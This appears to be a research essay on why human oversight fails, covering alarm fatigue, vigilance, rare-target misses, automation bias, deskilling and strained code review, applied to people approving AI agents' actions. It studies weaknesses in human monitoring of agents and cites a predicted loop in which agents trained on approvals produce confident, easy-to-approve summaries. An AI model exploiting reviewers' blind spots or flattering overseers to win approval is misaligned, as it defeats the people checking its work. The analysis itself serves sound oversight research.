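Staff could have prevented some of the alarms. One patient had a persistent irregular heartbeat of 130 to 135 beats a minute, and the alarm limit was 130. Nobody adjusted the settings, and the monitor produced an average of 211 alarms an hour for six days.

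Evidence of harm comes mainly from investigations and incident reports. Drew and colleagues describe a death that the press reported in 2010, in which a patient's monitor sounded several low-heart-rate alarms before a cardiac arrest. Nobody working on the unit that day recalled hearing them, and federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death. According to *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings*, the US Food and Drug Administration has reported 566 alarm-related deaths. Some of these may have had causes other than fatigue, such as an alarm limit that someone set wrongly. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, made alarm safety a national goal in 2014.

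### Security operations centres

A security operations centre is a team that watches an organisation's computer networks and decides which alerts indicate an attack. Published figures for daily alerts differ by a factor of more than a thousand. *From Hype to ROI* (2026) cites a median of about 100 a day, with the largest organisations approaching 1,000, and mentions reports of well over 10,000. Yang, Chen and colleagues measured network alerts at one working centre in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, and *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) gives the range at that centre as 24,000 to 134,000 a day.

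Part of the discrepancy probably comes from researchers counting different things. Many centres have software that combines several alerts from individual security tools into one alarm before an analyst sees them, so a centre can receive 100,000 alerts while its analysts see fewer.

At the centre that Yang and colleagues studied, only 0.01% of alerts, or about 2 to 13 a day, came from true attacks. Another 27% came from attempted attacks, and 49% came from what analysts call benign triggers, where the tool correctly detects suspicious behaviour that has a legitimate explanation. For example, a scheduled scan for weaknesses looks like an intruder testing the network.

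*99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) draws on a survey of 20 practitioners and interviews with 21 at seven security operations centres. The 99% in the title is one lead analyst's estimate, and he added that "we still have to look at them." When the researchers asked what counted as a false positive, most turned out to be benign triggers, which are alarms that work as designed but are set off by legitimate activity. One interviewee described a customer that sells drop tables, a kind of furniture. "Drop table" is also a command that deletes part of a database, so every sale set off an alarm for a database attack. The team could not turn the alarm off, because a real attack would look the same.

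This may explain a disagreement in the research. An earlier study by Kokulu and colleagues found that analysts did not consider false positives a significant problem. Analysts who count a benign trigger as a correct detection can say their tools are rarely wrong and still spend most of the day on alerts that need no action.

Incentives make the problem worse. Some centres judge analysts by how many cases they close, which rewards speed. Analysts at companies that monitor other firms' networks told Alahmadi and colleagues that they pass on almost anything suspicious, for fear of looking incompetent or incurring fines. Their customers then have to sort through the excess alerts.

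The best-known failure happened at the American retailer Target in 2013. A new $1.6 million detection system flagged malware meant to steal customers' card details. Analysts in Bangalore escalated the alarm to the security team in Minneapolis, which took no action. The system could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's staff had disabled that function. Alahmadi and colleagues think the team may have distrusted the alarm. They note that most centres avoid automatic responses because a false alarm could disrupt the business.

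*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) tested whether a high share of false alarms makes analysts worse at recognising attacks. Participants classified simulated alarms as true or false. For one group 50% of the alarms were false, and for the other 86%. The 86% group's median time was 40% longer, and its precision, the share of alarms called true that really were, was 47% lower. Sensitivity did not differ significantly between the groups.

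The lower precision is about what the base rate alone would produce. If both groups were equally accurate, recognising 80% of true alarms and wrongly accepting 20% of false ones, precision would still fall by about half, from 80% when half the alarms are false to 39% when 86% are. The experiment is therefore better evidence that false alarms waste time than that they impair judgement. It also can't show what months of false alarms would do.

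Analysts may also reach correct decisions for poor reasons. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) gave 12 full-time analysts six cases drawn from alarms at their own security operations centre. The analysts correctly classified 83% as true or false alarms, but only 39% of their explanations identified the actual cause. Neither expertise nor confidence predicted who would explain correctly. The 83% may overstate how well the analysts understood the alarms, because a guess between two answers is often right. The study also covers only one small team.

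### Removing and retuning alerts

If most alerts need no action, the obvious remedy is to show fewer of them. Some appear by mistake. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a reminder, meant for checking a newly admitted patient's home medicines, that also appeared when an outpatient doctor opened the record.

The evidence that removing alerts improves people's responses is weaker. Ancker and colleagues cite a children's hospital that retired irrelevant drug-interaction alerts, after which pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86%, meaning that acceptance doubled from 7% to 14%. But this could happen without any pharmacist changing their behaviour. If pharmacists accept 70 alerts out of 1,000 and the hospital removes 500 that they always override, they still accept the same 70, now out of 500, which is 14%. To find out whether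 attention has improved, a hospital must compare responses to the alerts it kept, before and after the removal.

*Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* directly measured how intensive-care nurses responded to alarms. After the nurses received a manual on handling alarms, the share they dealt with effectively rose from 38.9% to 46.9%, but more than half of the alarms still did not get an effective response.

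Security teams can also rewrite the rules that generate alerts. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) found that rules cause significantly more work when they have no limit on repeated alerts or do not distinguish successful attacks from failed ones. Broad rules, which engineers write hoping to catch more, also increased the workload. The researchers applied their design principles at a working centre and report that the workload fell while coverage stayed the same. Coverage is a useful safeguard because it describes what the rules can detect, but it does not measure how many attacks they miss.

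Studies of hospital alerts rarely measure missed harm. O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed 44 studies, of which 18 reported on strategies to reduce alert fatigue and only five assessed clinical outcomes.

An invented example shows why the missing measurements matter. Suppose that 1,000 alerts include 20 real problems and staff act on 40% of the real ones, so they handle 8. The hospital then removes 700 alerts, which happen to include 2 of the real problems:

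| | Before | After, response unchanged | After, response rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts shown | 1,000 | 300 | 300 |
| Real problems among them | 20 | 18 | 18 |
| Share of real problems that staff act on | 40% | 40% | 70% |
| Real problems handled | 8 | 7.2 | 12.6 |

Removing the alerts benefits patients only if staff then act on more than 44% (8 out of 18) of real problems. If they still act on 40%, the removal saves them time but leads to slightly more harm than before.

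A rise of that size is plausible. If the association that Ancker and colleagues found is causal, cutting repeats from 26% of reminders to 6% would multiply acceptance by about 1.5. The same factor here would raise the response rate from 40% to about 61%, and staff would handle 11 real problems. This is only a rough guide, because accepting a reminder is different from dealing with a real problem. The calculation also treats all problems as equally serious, and removing alerts could still be a mistake if one of the two lost alerts would have prevented a death.

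A hospital can check for such losses by recording an alert silently for some time before removing it. Drew and colleagues used their records for a similar check and found that none of the 4,361 alarms for accelerated ventricular rhythm was associated with an emergency call for a cardiac or respiratory arrest. That is good evidence for silencing this alarm, at least in that hospital.

The check needs repeating, because the reason for a removal can disappear. Security teams add exclusions to detection rules to suppress false positives, and *The Exclusion Ratchet* reports that these exclusions accumulate and persist. For example, a team may exclude a machine because it runs scheduled scans. If an intruder later takes over that machine, the exclusion will also hide the intruder's scans.

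## Why people miss rare errors in reliable systems

Removing false alerts leaves staff with fewer to ignore, but people also miss errors when a system goes wrong so rarely that they can watch it for hours without seeing one. The vigilance decrement, the low-prevalence effect and automation bias all contribute. Psychologists call a target's base rate its prevalence, and the low-prevalence effect means that people miss a target more often the rarer it is, even when they have just started looking and have as much time as they like.

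### The vigilance decrement

The psychologist Norman Mackworth began studying the problem during the Second World War, when radar operators detected less the longer they watched, according to *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios* (2025). In his clock test, published in 1948, people watched a pointer move around a blank dial in regular steps and responded to occasional double steps. They caught about 85% of the double steps in the first half-hour and about 75% in the second, and the rate changed little for the rest of the two-hour session. Later studies have found a similar time course. The decline typically occurs within the first 20 to 35 minutes, and half of it within the first 15, according to *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection* (2021).

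*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews 75 years of this research. Mackworth found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or eliminate the decline, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. In a later experiment with a similar clock, 30-second interruptions every five minutes greatly reduced the decline.

Researchers have argued since the 1960s about whether people become worse at telling signals from other events (lower sensitivity, or d′) or demand more evidence before they report a signal (a higher decision criterion). Early experiments gave contradictory answers. A 1995 meta-analysis by See and colleagues combined 138 conditions from 42 studies and found that sensitivity fell in the great majority of conditions, by 0.71 standard deviations on average.

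Thomson and colleagues later objected that many of these falls in sensitivity could be artefacts. People in vigilance experiments raise very few false alarms. If they become stricter about what they report, their catch rate falls, but their false alarm rate is already close to zero and can't fall much further. As a result, d′, the measure of sensitivity, falls even though their ability hasn't changed. To test this, the researchers asked people to spot the names of four-legged animals and included some names of other creatures, which produced more false alarms. When they compared only the targets and these similar words, people still became stricter but their sensitivity did not fall. Klein and Feltmate accept that some measured losses of sensitivity are artefacts, but think dismissing them all is unwarranted.

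Probability matching, a possible cause of alert fatigue, may also explain why people need stronger evidence to report a signal as a session goes on. They may start out expecting more signals than there are, then respond less often as they learn the true rate. If so, part of the decline in detection comes from learning the base rate rather than from tiredness.

Other explanations concern attention itself. According to the resource account, monitoring is demanding and uses up a limited mental capacity faster than the person can restore it. According to the mind-wandering account, monitoring is so dull that people start thinking about something else. Making the task more eventful should therefore help if the person is bored but hurt if they are exhausted. A short break should help in either case, which may be why the success of breaks has not settled the argument. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026),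 in *Advances in vigilance research*, still describe the cause as an open question.

The psychologist Donald Broadbent concluded in 1971 that the vigilance decrement, a decline in detection over time, occurs when signals appear briefly and vanish, but not when a signal stays until someone responds. A person watching an agent's trace scroll past faces brief signals. An approval request waits for an answer, so the vigilance decrement may not explain why the refusal rate of Anthropic's testers fell over a session.

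### Rare targets

The low-prevalence effect, in which people miss more targets when targets are rare, doesn't depend on how long they have been watching. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people search cluttered images for a target. They missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

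The team later used X-ray images of luggage. WBUR (2011) reported a typical result for 20 bags containing guns or knives. Searchers missed about four of the weapons when these bags were mixed with 20 harmless ones, and eight or nine when they were among 1,000 bags in total. The searchers were volunteers rather than airport screeners, according to Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, but later research found the effect in professional screeners too.

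Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested radiologists during their normal work. Over nine months they slipped 100 breast X-rays, 50 with cancer and 50 without, into the screening workload of a hospital practice with 14 radiologists. The extra cases raised the share of cancers from about 0.3% to about 1%, too little for anyone to notice. Nine months after the last X-ray was added, six of the radiologists read all 100 in a laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer.

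| | In the clinic (about 1% cancers) | In the laboratory (50% cancers) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy cases flagged | 20% | 27% |

In the clinic, the practice missed 15 cancers. In the laboratory, all six radiologists found the same seven of these, and at least one radiologist found each of the other eight, so the images contained visible evidence. The difference in false alarms could be due to chance. Besides the base rate, the two settings differed in that the radiologists knew the laboratory cases were a test. The researchers argue that this should have made the radiologists less careful, but knowing that someone will score every answer could also make people more thorough.

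How often people miss a target depends on how rare that kind of target is, as well as on how rare targets are overall. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches from a game in which players screened luggage for 78 illegal items. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared in more than 1% of searches, but only 27% of those that appeared in less than 0.15%, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Similarly, a reviewer of agent actions may see a harmful request every day, usually a careless file deletion, and still miss the year's only request to send a password to a stranger.

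*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed stronger evidence before reporting one. This decision criterion was higher by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect, while people's sensitivity, their ability to tell targets from non-targets, did not reliably change. Professionals shifted about as much as novices. The true average is probably below 1.8, because smaller studies reported larger shifts, which often means that small studies with weak results went unpublished. The researchers also could not obtain usable data for more than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that qualified.

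The shift was larger in studies where people learned after every search whether they had been right. When targets are rare, nearly all of this feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. Radiologists and screeners seldom get immediate feedback, so Caruso and colleagues think laboratory studies may exaggerate the effect. However, people overseeing agents could get feedback almost constantly, because each approved command that appears to work suggests that approving it was right, even if it causes damage that is discovered later.

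Some misses may be mistaken key presses. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found that people get used to answering "nothing there" and press the key before they can stop themselves. When people could correct their previous answer, they caught many of these mistakes. Such mistakes cannot explain much of what happened in the clinic, where radiologists write a report on each case, but they could matter for a developer who approves commands with one keystroke. In other experiments, forcing people to wait before answering has not eliminated the effect.

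Lapses of attention could also look like a stricter criterion, because someone whose mind is wandering neither reports targets nor raises false alarms. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people with targets in either 10% or 50% of searches. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, they attribute most misses of rare targets to these lapses. If they are right, the low-prevalence effect and the vigilance decrement share a cause.

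### How strict a reviewer should be

Demanding more evidence when errors are rare is often correct. The best criterion follows from the base rate and the costs of the two kinds of mistake. Suppose a command looks somewhat suspicious. Its likelihood ratio is the probability that a harmful command would look like this, divided by the probability that a harmless one would. If a share p of all commands is harmful, then by Bayes' rule:

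odds that this command is harmful = likelihood ratio × p / (1 − p)

Allowing the command risks the cost of a miss, and refusing it risks the cost of a false alarm. Refusing is cheaper on average when the odds that the command is harmful, multiplied by the cost of a miss, exceed the cost of a false alarm. Substituting the first formula and rearranging gives the rule to refuse when:

likelihood ratio > ((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

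If half of all commands are harmful and both mistakes cost the same, the threshold is 1, so the reviewer should refuse anything that looks more like a harmful command than a harmless one. If 1% are harmful, the threshold is 99. It returns to 1 only if a miss costs 99 times as much as a false alarm. The table shows what this means for a reviewer with a d′ of 2 who follows the rule exactly:

| Base rate | Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Threshold | Catch rate | False alarm rate |
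|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 84% | 16% |
| 10% | 1 | 9 | 46% | 1.8% |
| 1% | 1 | 99 | 10% | 0.05% |
| 1% | 99 | 1 | 84% | 16% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 0.1 | 98% | 56% |

In the third row, a perfectly rational reviewer lets through nine harmful commands out of ten. The two kinds of error are seldom equally bad in practice, since wrongly refusing a command may waste a minute and losing a database may waste weeks. But when harmful commands are rare, a stricter reviewer refuses many harmless commands for each harmful one caught. In the fourth row, the reviewer refuses about 157 harmless commands out of 1,000 to catch eight of the ten harmful ones, and few developers would put up with that. Catching more without refusing more harmless commands would take a higher d′.

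The same theory suggests that the radiologists may not have been making a mistake. If we treat the practice as a single observer, its error rates imply a threshold of about 0.6 in the laboratory and 1.2 in the clinic. At a base rate of 1%, a threshold of 1.2 is right for someone who considers missing a cancer about 80 times as bad as recalling a healthy woman for more tests. A hospital that considers it 500 times as bad should want its radiologists to flag far more cases. These estimates are rough because they rest on 100 cases and combine 14 people.

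Raising the value of finding a target should partly offset its rarity, because the formula also includes how bad each kind of error is. The title of *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (2023) states that "reward diminishes the low prevalence effect". Telling people that a target matters seems to do less. The researchers who ran the mammography study write in Scientific American that people have surprisingly little voluntary control over how they search, and that reminding yourself that a rare target is important won't change this.

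### Planting known errors

If people miss targets because they are rare, planting more of them should help, and this is one of the few remedies that have worked. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven changes to the search task, including slower responses and searching in pairs, and only one helped, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (2017). For that one, they inserted short bursts in which targets were common and people learned whether they were right. The bursts also increased false alarms, as expected if people had simply become more willing to report a target.

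In the first experiment of *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students searched for a letter T among Ls in 250 displays, 10% of which contained a T. Planting 50 more displays with a known target raised the catch rate for the real targets, and scattering these displays through the work was as effective as presenting them in a burst.

In the later experiments people searched for two different letters, T and O, and the researchers varied how often they planted each. The benefit depended on which letter they planted. When every planted target was the same letter, people became better at finding that letter but no better at finding the other. In the fourth experiment, in which 80% of the planted targets were one letter, these were the catch rates for the real targets:

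| | Without planted targets | With planted targets |
|---|---|---|
| Letter planted often | 70.5% | 78.9% |
| Letter planted rarely | 66.9% | 69.9% |
| Both letters | 68.7% | 74.4% |

The gain for the rarely planted letter could be due to chance. Eye tracking in the third experiment showed that planted targets led people to look first at shapes that resembled them, but not to look at more shapes overall, which may explain the difference. Telling people afterwards whether they had found a planted target was not essential, but the researchers recommend it because people who miss the target otherwise never learn that it was there.

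This limits how much planted errors can improve the review of agents' actions. If a company plants commands to delete folders, its reviewers may learn to notice deletions but still miss an unusual data transfer. Becker and colleagues raise the same concern about airports, where threats vary too much for fake images to cover them all. They also cite research in which screeners detected more threats at airports that had adopted Threat Image Projection than at airports that had not. The system's performance data are classified, so outsiders cannot check how large the benefit is. Broader categories might work better than the letters did, because people can search for "weapons" in general and not only for a particular shape, but nobody has yet shown that planting a few kinds of weapon helps people find the others.

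Planting enough errors to change people's expectations also takes up a lot of their attention. In the first experiment, one display in six was a test, and a quarter of all displays contained a target. If one agent request in 1,000 is harmful, raising the share of harmful requests to 5% would require about 52 planted requests for every 1,000 real ones. The system would also have to avoid carrying out a planted request when someone approved it.

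Fewer planted errors are needed if the aim is only to measure the catch rate, as in the mammography study, where the planted cases were too rare to change how the radiologists worked. A company can't easily use the same errors both to measure the catch rate and to make reviewers more alert, because planting enough to make them more alert also inflates the measured rate. Planting errors also may not be the best use of the time. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) found that inserting known cases did not lead readers to detect more cancers than having two people read each scan.

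### Accepting the machine's answer

Unlike the searchers in these experiments, people who have a machine's conclusions to rely on may check the machine too rarely (complacency) or follow it when it is wrong (automation bias). *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), a review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, attributes both to how people allocate attention. Complacency appears mainly when people have other tasks and shift their attention from the machine to those tasks. Automation bias leads people to overlook problems that the machine fails to report and to act on its wrong recommendations. Experts are prone to both, and the review found that practice does not cure complacency and that instructions do not prevent automation bias.

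In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate breast X-rays on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves. The first ten were all correct, and then 12 of the next 40 were wrong. These are the shares of X-rays that radiologists rated correctly:

| Experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
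|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Less experienced radiologists erred more often, but even the most experienced gave a wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. A wrong rating may be only one step off on the scale, so it does not always mean a missed cancer. Nearly a third of the suggestions in the main set were wrong, so the rarity of errors cannot explain the result.

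Language models can have a similar effect. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) randomly divided 44 doctors in Pakistan, who had all taken a course on using AI, into two groups. The doctors diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT, and for one group the researchers had inserted errors into the advice on three of the cases. That group scored 73%, and the group with correct advice scored 85%. If the errors affected only those three cases, the doctors' scores on them were about 23 percentage points lower.

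Automation bias may not explain all of this gap. The comparison group received correct advice, which may have raised its score above what doctors manage alone. Measuring how much wrong advice worsens doctors' performance would require a third group that received no advice. The study was also small and used written cases instead of patients.

Both experiments contained far more errors than a reliable system would. Frequent errors give people reason to be suspicious, so someone who has seen a system succeed 500 times in a row may be even more willing to accept its next answer. But a doctor responsible for a real patient may check more carefully. Asking people to record their own judgment before they see the machine's can reduce the bias, though it takes longer.

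### Losing the skill to check

Even a reviewer who wants to check the machine's answer needs to know how. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in factories and power plants run by automatic controls. Designers automate a task because people do it unreliably, then ask a person to make sure the machine does it properly and to take over when it can't. Mackworth's research had shown that people cannot watch for rare events for long. Operators also lose the skill needed to take over, because the machine does the work and they no longer practise it. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

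Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply the argument to AI agents and summarise it as "oversight degrades the overseer". Their reasoning goes like this:

1. An agent does work that its user used to do, so the user gets less practice at the task and at thinking critically about it.
2. The user's skill declines, and so does their understanding of what the agent is doing.
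3. The user therefore catches fewer errors and relies more on shortcuts, such as trusting an explanation because it reads well.
4. Developers treat the user's approvals as evidence that the agent did well and train later versions on them.
5. Those versions produce confident summaries and simple plans that are easy to approve, which makes the user's judgment worse still.

The evidence is strongest for the shortcuts people take when they check a system's work. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study of experienced developers using real coding agents. The developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its automated tests. The study doesn't show whether they had checked more carefully in the past.

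The evidence that skills decline comes mostly from uses of AI other than overseeing agents. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies of deskilling and weaker critical thinking among people who use AI tools, and early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. But essay writers are producing text, not overseeing an agent, and weaker connectivity during the task does not show that they would miss more errors afterwards. For agents, Mitchell and colleagues rely largely on developers' reports that the work is dull and that they feel distant from the code. Developers may describe these feelings accurately and still be unable to tell whether their skill has changed.

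The last two steps are a prediction. Companies do train models on human feedback, and other research has found that people prefer models that flatter them. But Mitchell and colleagues call the feedback loop "potential" and cite no case of an agent that became harder to oversee because tired users had approved its work. The loop would weaken if developers trained on whether the code worked rather than whether someone accepted it.

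Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns a page for someone to judge, while an agent takes actions that someone must authorise as a long plan unfolds, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. This reply is reasonable, but it doesn't show that skills decline. Some users may learn an agent's typical mistakes by working with it and get better at catching them, even as their own programming gets worse.

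To test the skill-loss argument, researchers could assign some developers to supervise agents all the time and others to spend one day a week programming without them, then plant the same errors in both groups' work at the start and after a year. If the argument is right, the first group's d′, its ability to tell errors from correct work, should fall further. A falling catch rate alone wouldn't be enough evidence, because developers who had only learned that errors are rare would also catch fewer.

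Some of the remedies Mitchell and colleagues propose are worth trying before such a study exists, because they also address better-established problems. Breaks and task rotation counter the vigilance decrement, and planted errors would reveal a decline whatever its cause. Regular practice without the agent is harder to justify to an employer who bought the agent to save time. This practice matters most for people who learned the job with an agent, since they may never have had the skill that others risk losing.

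## Why long outputs outrun human review

Even an alert reviewer who knows the job will miss errors in an output that is too long to read. Reading time grows in proportion to length, but the work of comparing parts with each other can grow much faster. A document with 10 sections has 45 pairs that might contradict each other, and a document with 100 sections has 4,950. The two sections in most pairs are unrelated, but a reviewer may have to read both to find that out.

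A reviewer who runs short of time reads a sample. Suppose they read a random 30% of an output and notice every error the sample reveals. They catch 30% of the errors that show in a single place, such as a misspelt name. Other errors show only when the reviewer compares two distant passages, such as one function that sends a distance in feet and another that expects metres. The reviewer catches these only if both passages are in the sample, which happens about 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3).

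In practice people don't sample at random. They read where something looks odd, so a tidy output may get less attention than it needs.

### Size and speed in code review

In 2006 Smart Bear, which sold code review software, published figures on how much code a person can review. For ten months, 50 developers at Cisco had reviewed every change to a teleconferencing product before adding it to the shared code. According to Smart Bear's own account, *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* on AgileConnection, they carried out 2,500 reviews covering 3.2 million lines. The developers found far fewer defects per thousand lines when a change was longer than about 200 lines. Dr. Dobb's, a programming magazine, reported that reviewers did best at about 300 lines an hour or slower, and that their effectiveness fell steeply after about an hour.

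These figures are twenty years old and less reliable than they look. According to the weblog mikeconley.ca, the defect records in Smart Bear's tool were not wholly reliable, so the researchers picked 300 reviews at random and counted defects from the discussions. They counted any change the review led to as a defect, whether it was a clearer variable name or a fix for a serious bug. In several cases, reviewers spent very different amounts of time on the same code.

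The study also could not measure what share of the defects reviewers caught, because nobody knew how many the code contained. Long changes may have had fewer defects per line, for example if many of them only renamed something throughout the product. The same pattern would appear if reviewers made about the same number of comments on every change. Three comments on 100 lines is 30 per thousand lines, while three on 1,000 lines is 3 per thousand. Reviewers would still be neglecting the longer changes, but 200 lines would not be a threshold.

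Later research supports the general point. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which the size of a change and its spread across files affected how hard reviewers had to work and how well they detected defects.

At 300 lines an hour, a 2,000-line change takes 6.7 hours to review. If a reviewer is effective for only an hour at a time, that means seven sessions, and someone with one free hour a day needs more than a working week. A reviewer with two hours can either read 600 lines carefully, the 30% sample in the earlier example, or read everything at 1,000 lines an hour, more than three times the speed at which Cisco's reviewers did best.

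Splitting the change into ten 200-line changes would let the reviewer start each one fresh, but the review would still take 6.7 hours in total. Splitting it would also separate some passages that the reviewer needs to compare.

### Twice as many changes to review

AI tools have increased the volume of code faster than companies have added reviewers. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer asked them to use AI to double their output, measured in merged pull requests, within a year. A pull request is a set of changes that a developer proposes for others to review, and merging it adds the changes to the shared code.

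The company reached the target in the tenth month. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. By then the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI. The company had also grown, so the total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold. The number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so the load on each reviewer doubled.

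The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, still well under the 200 lines at which Cisco's reviewers began to struggle. But the average developer changed about 12,500 lines in April 2026, compared with about 5,200 a month before the target. At 300 lines an hour, a colleague would need about 42 hours to read one developer's monthly output, up from about 17. Some of those lines were probably in generated files that nobody needs to read closely, so the actual reading time is lower, but it has still more than doubled.

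The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share in which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Combining these percentages with the growth in volume gives a rough picture of what happened, for every 100 pull requests that the company handled in early 2025:

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed it and commented | 39 | 65 |
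| A person approved it without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

Reviews with comments rose by about two thirds, only slightly faster than the number of reviewers. Each reviewer therefore commented on about as many pull requests as before, and the median stayed at roughly three a month, He and colleagues report. Nearly all of the extra pull requests received either a silent approval or no human review, and the number with no human review rose about ninefold. Automated review filled much of the gap, rising from about 19% of pull requests to 84%.

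A reviewer who approves 20 lines without comment may have read them carefully and found nothing wrong. Reviewers also didn't automatically approve AI-written code. When the researchers compared pull requests by the same developer in the same month, adjusting for size, those labelled as AI-written received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to merge after the first human review.

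But careful review did not get faster. Before the rise in volume, the slowest tenth of the pull requests that reviewers commented on took at least 63 hours from first commit to merge. That threshold peaked at about 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026. The company's overall times recovered because more pull requests skipped careful review, some through automatic approval.

### Why stable revert rates are weak evidence

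The share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo the whole of an earlier change, fell slightly. If weaker review had let more bad code through, one might expect that share to rise. The merge rate, which the researchers call essentially flat, fell from 91% to 85%.

Like an approval rate, the merge rate shows little about the quality of review. Reverts are better evidence because they depend on what happens after the merge. Many changes that visibly broke the product would probably have led to more reverts, so He and colleagues reasonably conclude that quality did not drop suddenly.

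But the revert rate depends on both how many defective changes developers submit and what share of them reviewers catch. Suppose before the company adopted AI, 50 in every 1,000 changes were defective and reviewers caught 60% of them, so 20 got through. If AI tools then cut the number of defective changes to 30 in every 1,000 and reviewers caught only a third of them, 20 would still get through. The revert rate would stay the same even though the catch rate had fallen by almost half.

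Reverts also miss many defects. A defect leads to a revert only if someone notices it, traces it to a particular change and decides to undo that change instead of patching it. Undiscovered security holes cause no reverts, and neither does working code that nobody can understand a year later. Rising volume also lowers the revert rate, because this month's reverts mostly undo changes from earlier, when there were fewer changes, but the rate divides those reverts by this month's larger total.

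The estimates for bug fixes are less reassuring. At the level of AI use in April 2026, the researchers estimate that each developer was submitting 2.6 times as many bug-fix pull requests as without AI, compared with 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. The extra fixes may have repaired old bugs that developers finally had time for, or new ones that AI tools had introduced. The researchers could not tell which, because they had no access to the company's bug tracker. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature, but this check would miss bugs that a colleague fixed or that took longer to appear.

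This company gave its developers AI tools without a spending limit and published a numerical target, so other companies may see less growth and less strain on reviewers. Measuring how its reviewers' catch rate changed would have required planting defects for them to find.

### Open-source projects

Public code shows a similar loss of comment per line but a smaller drop in the share of changes that people review. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, studied 2,135 public code repositories belonging to AI developers and larger organisations with AI projects. They compared early 2024, before agents that write code were common, with October 2025 to June 2026. They could identify AI use only where it left a trace, so some of the "other" pull requests below also contain AI-written code:

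| | Early 2024 | June 2026, AI use detected | June 2026, other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged pull requests with a human review | about 78% | 71% | 79% |
| Human comments per 1,000 lines reviewed | 3.96 | 1.44 | 1.82 |

The table leaves out 42 accounts that each merged at least 300 pull requests in some quarter. People reviewed about half of these accounts' pull requests in early 2024 and a fifth in June 2026. The researchers identified the accounts by volume alone, so some of the accounts may not be using AI.

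The gap in review rates between AI-written and other pull requests disappears if one weights projects by their number of regular contributors instead of the number of pull requests they merge. The fall in comments per line is more robust, since it also appears in the 332 repositories that were active throughout.

Much of that fall comes from longer pull requests. The published totals imply that reviewed pull requests without detected AI use grew from an average of about 370 lines in early 2024 to 600 in June 2026, while the average number of comments on each fell from about 1.4 to 1.1. Whether reviewers were less thorough depends on what the extra lines contained. The count includes generated files and code copied from elsewhere, and AI tools may also use more lines to do the same job.

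Bodkin and colleagues propose a check that doesn't require anyone to read everything. Independent auditors would pick a piece of work and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If they couldn't, the company would have to pause any release that depended on it. If a share f of all work would fail, the chance that n randomly chosen audits find at least one failure is:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

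No company has tried these audits yet, but at a failure rate of 25%, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. At 5%, the same chance requires 90 audits. The number depends on how common the problem is, not on how much code the company writes, so audits are a practical way to discover that a team has stopped understanding its own work. They are much less useful for finding one particular error, because most work is never audited.

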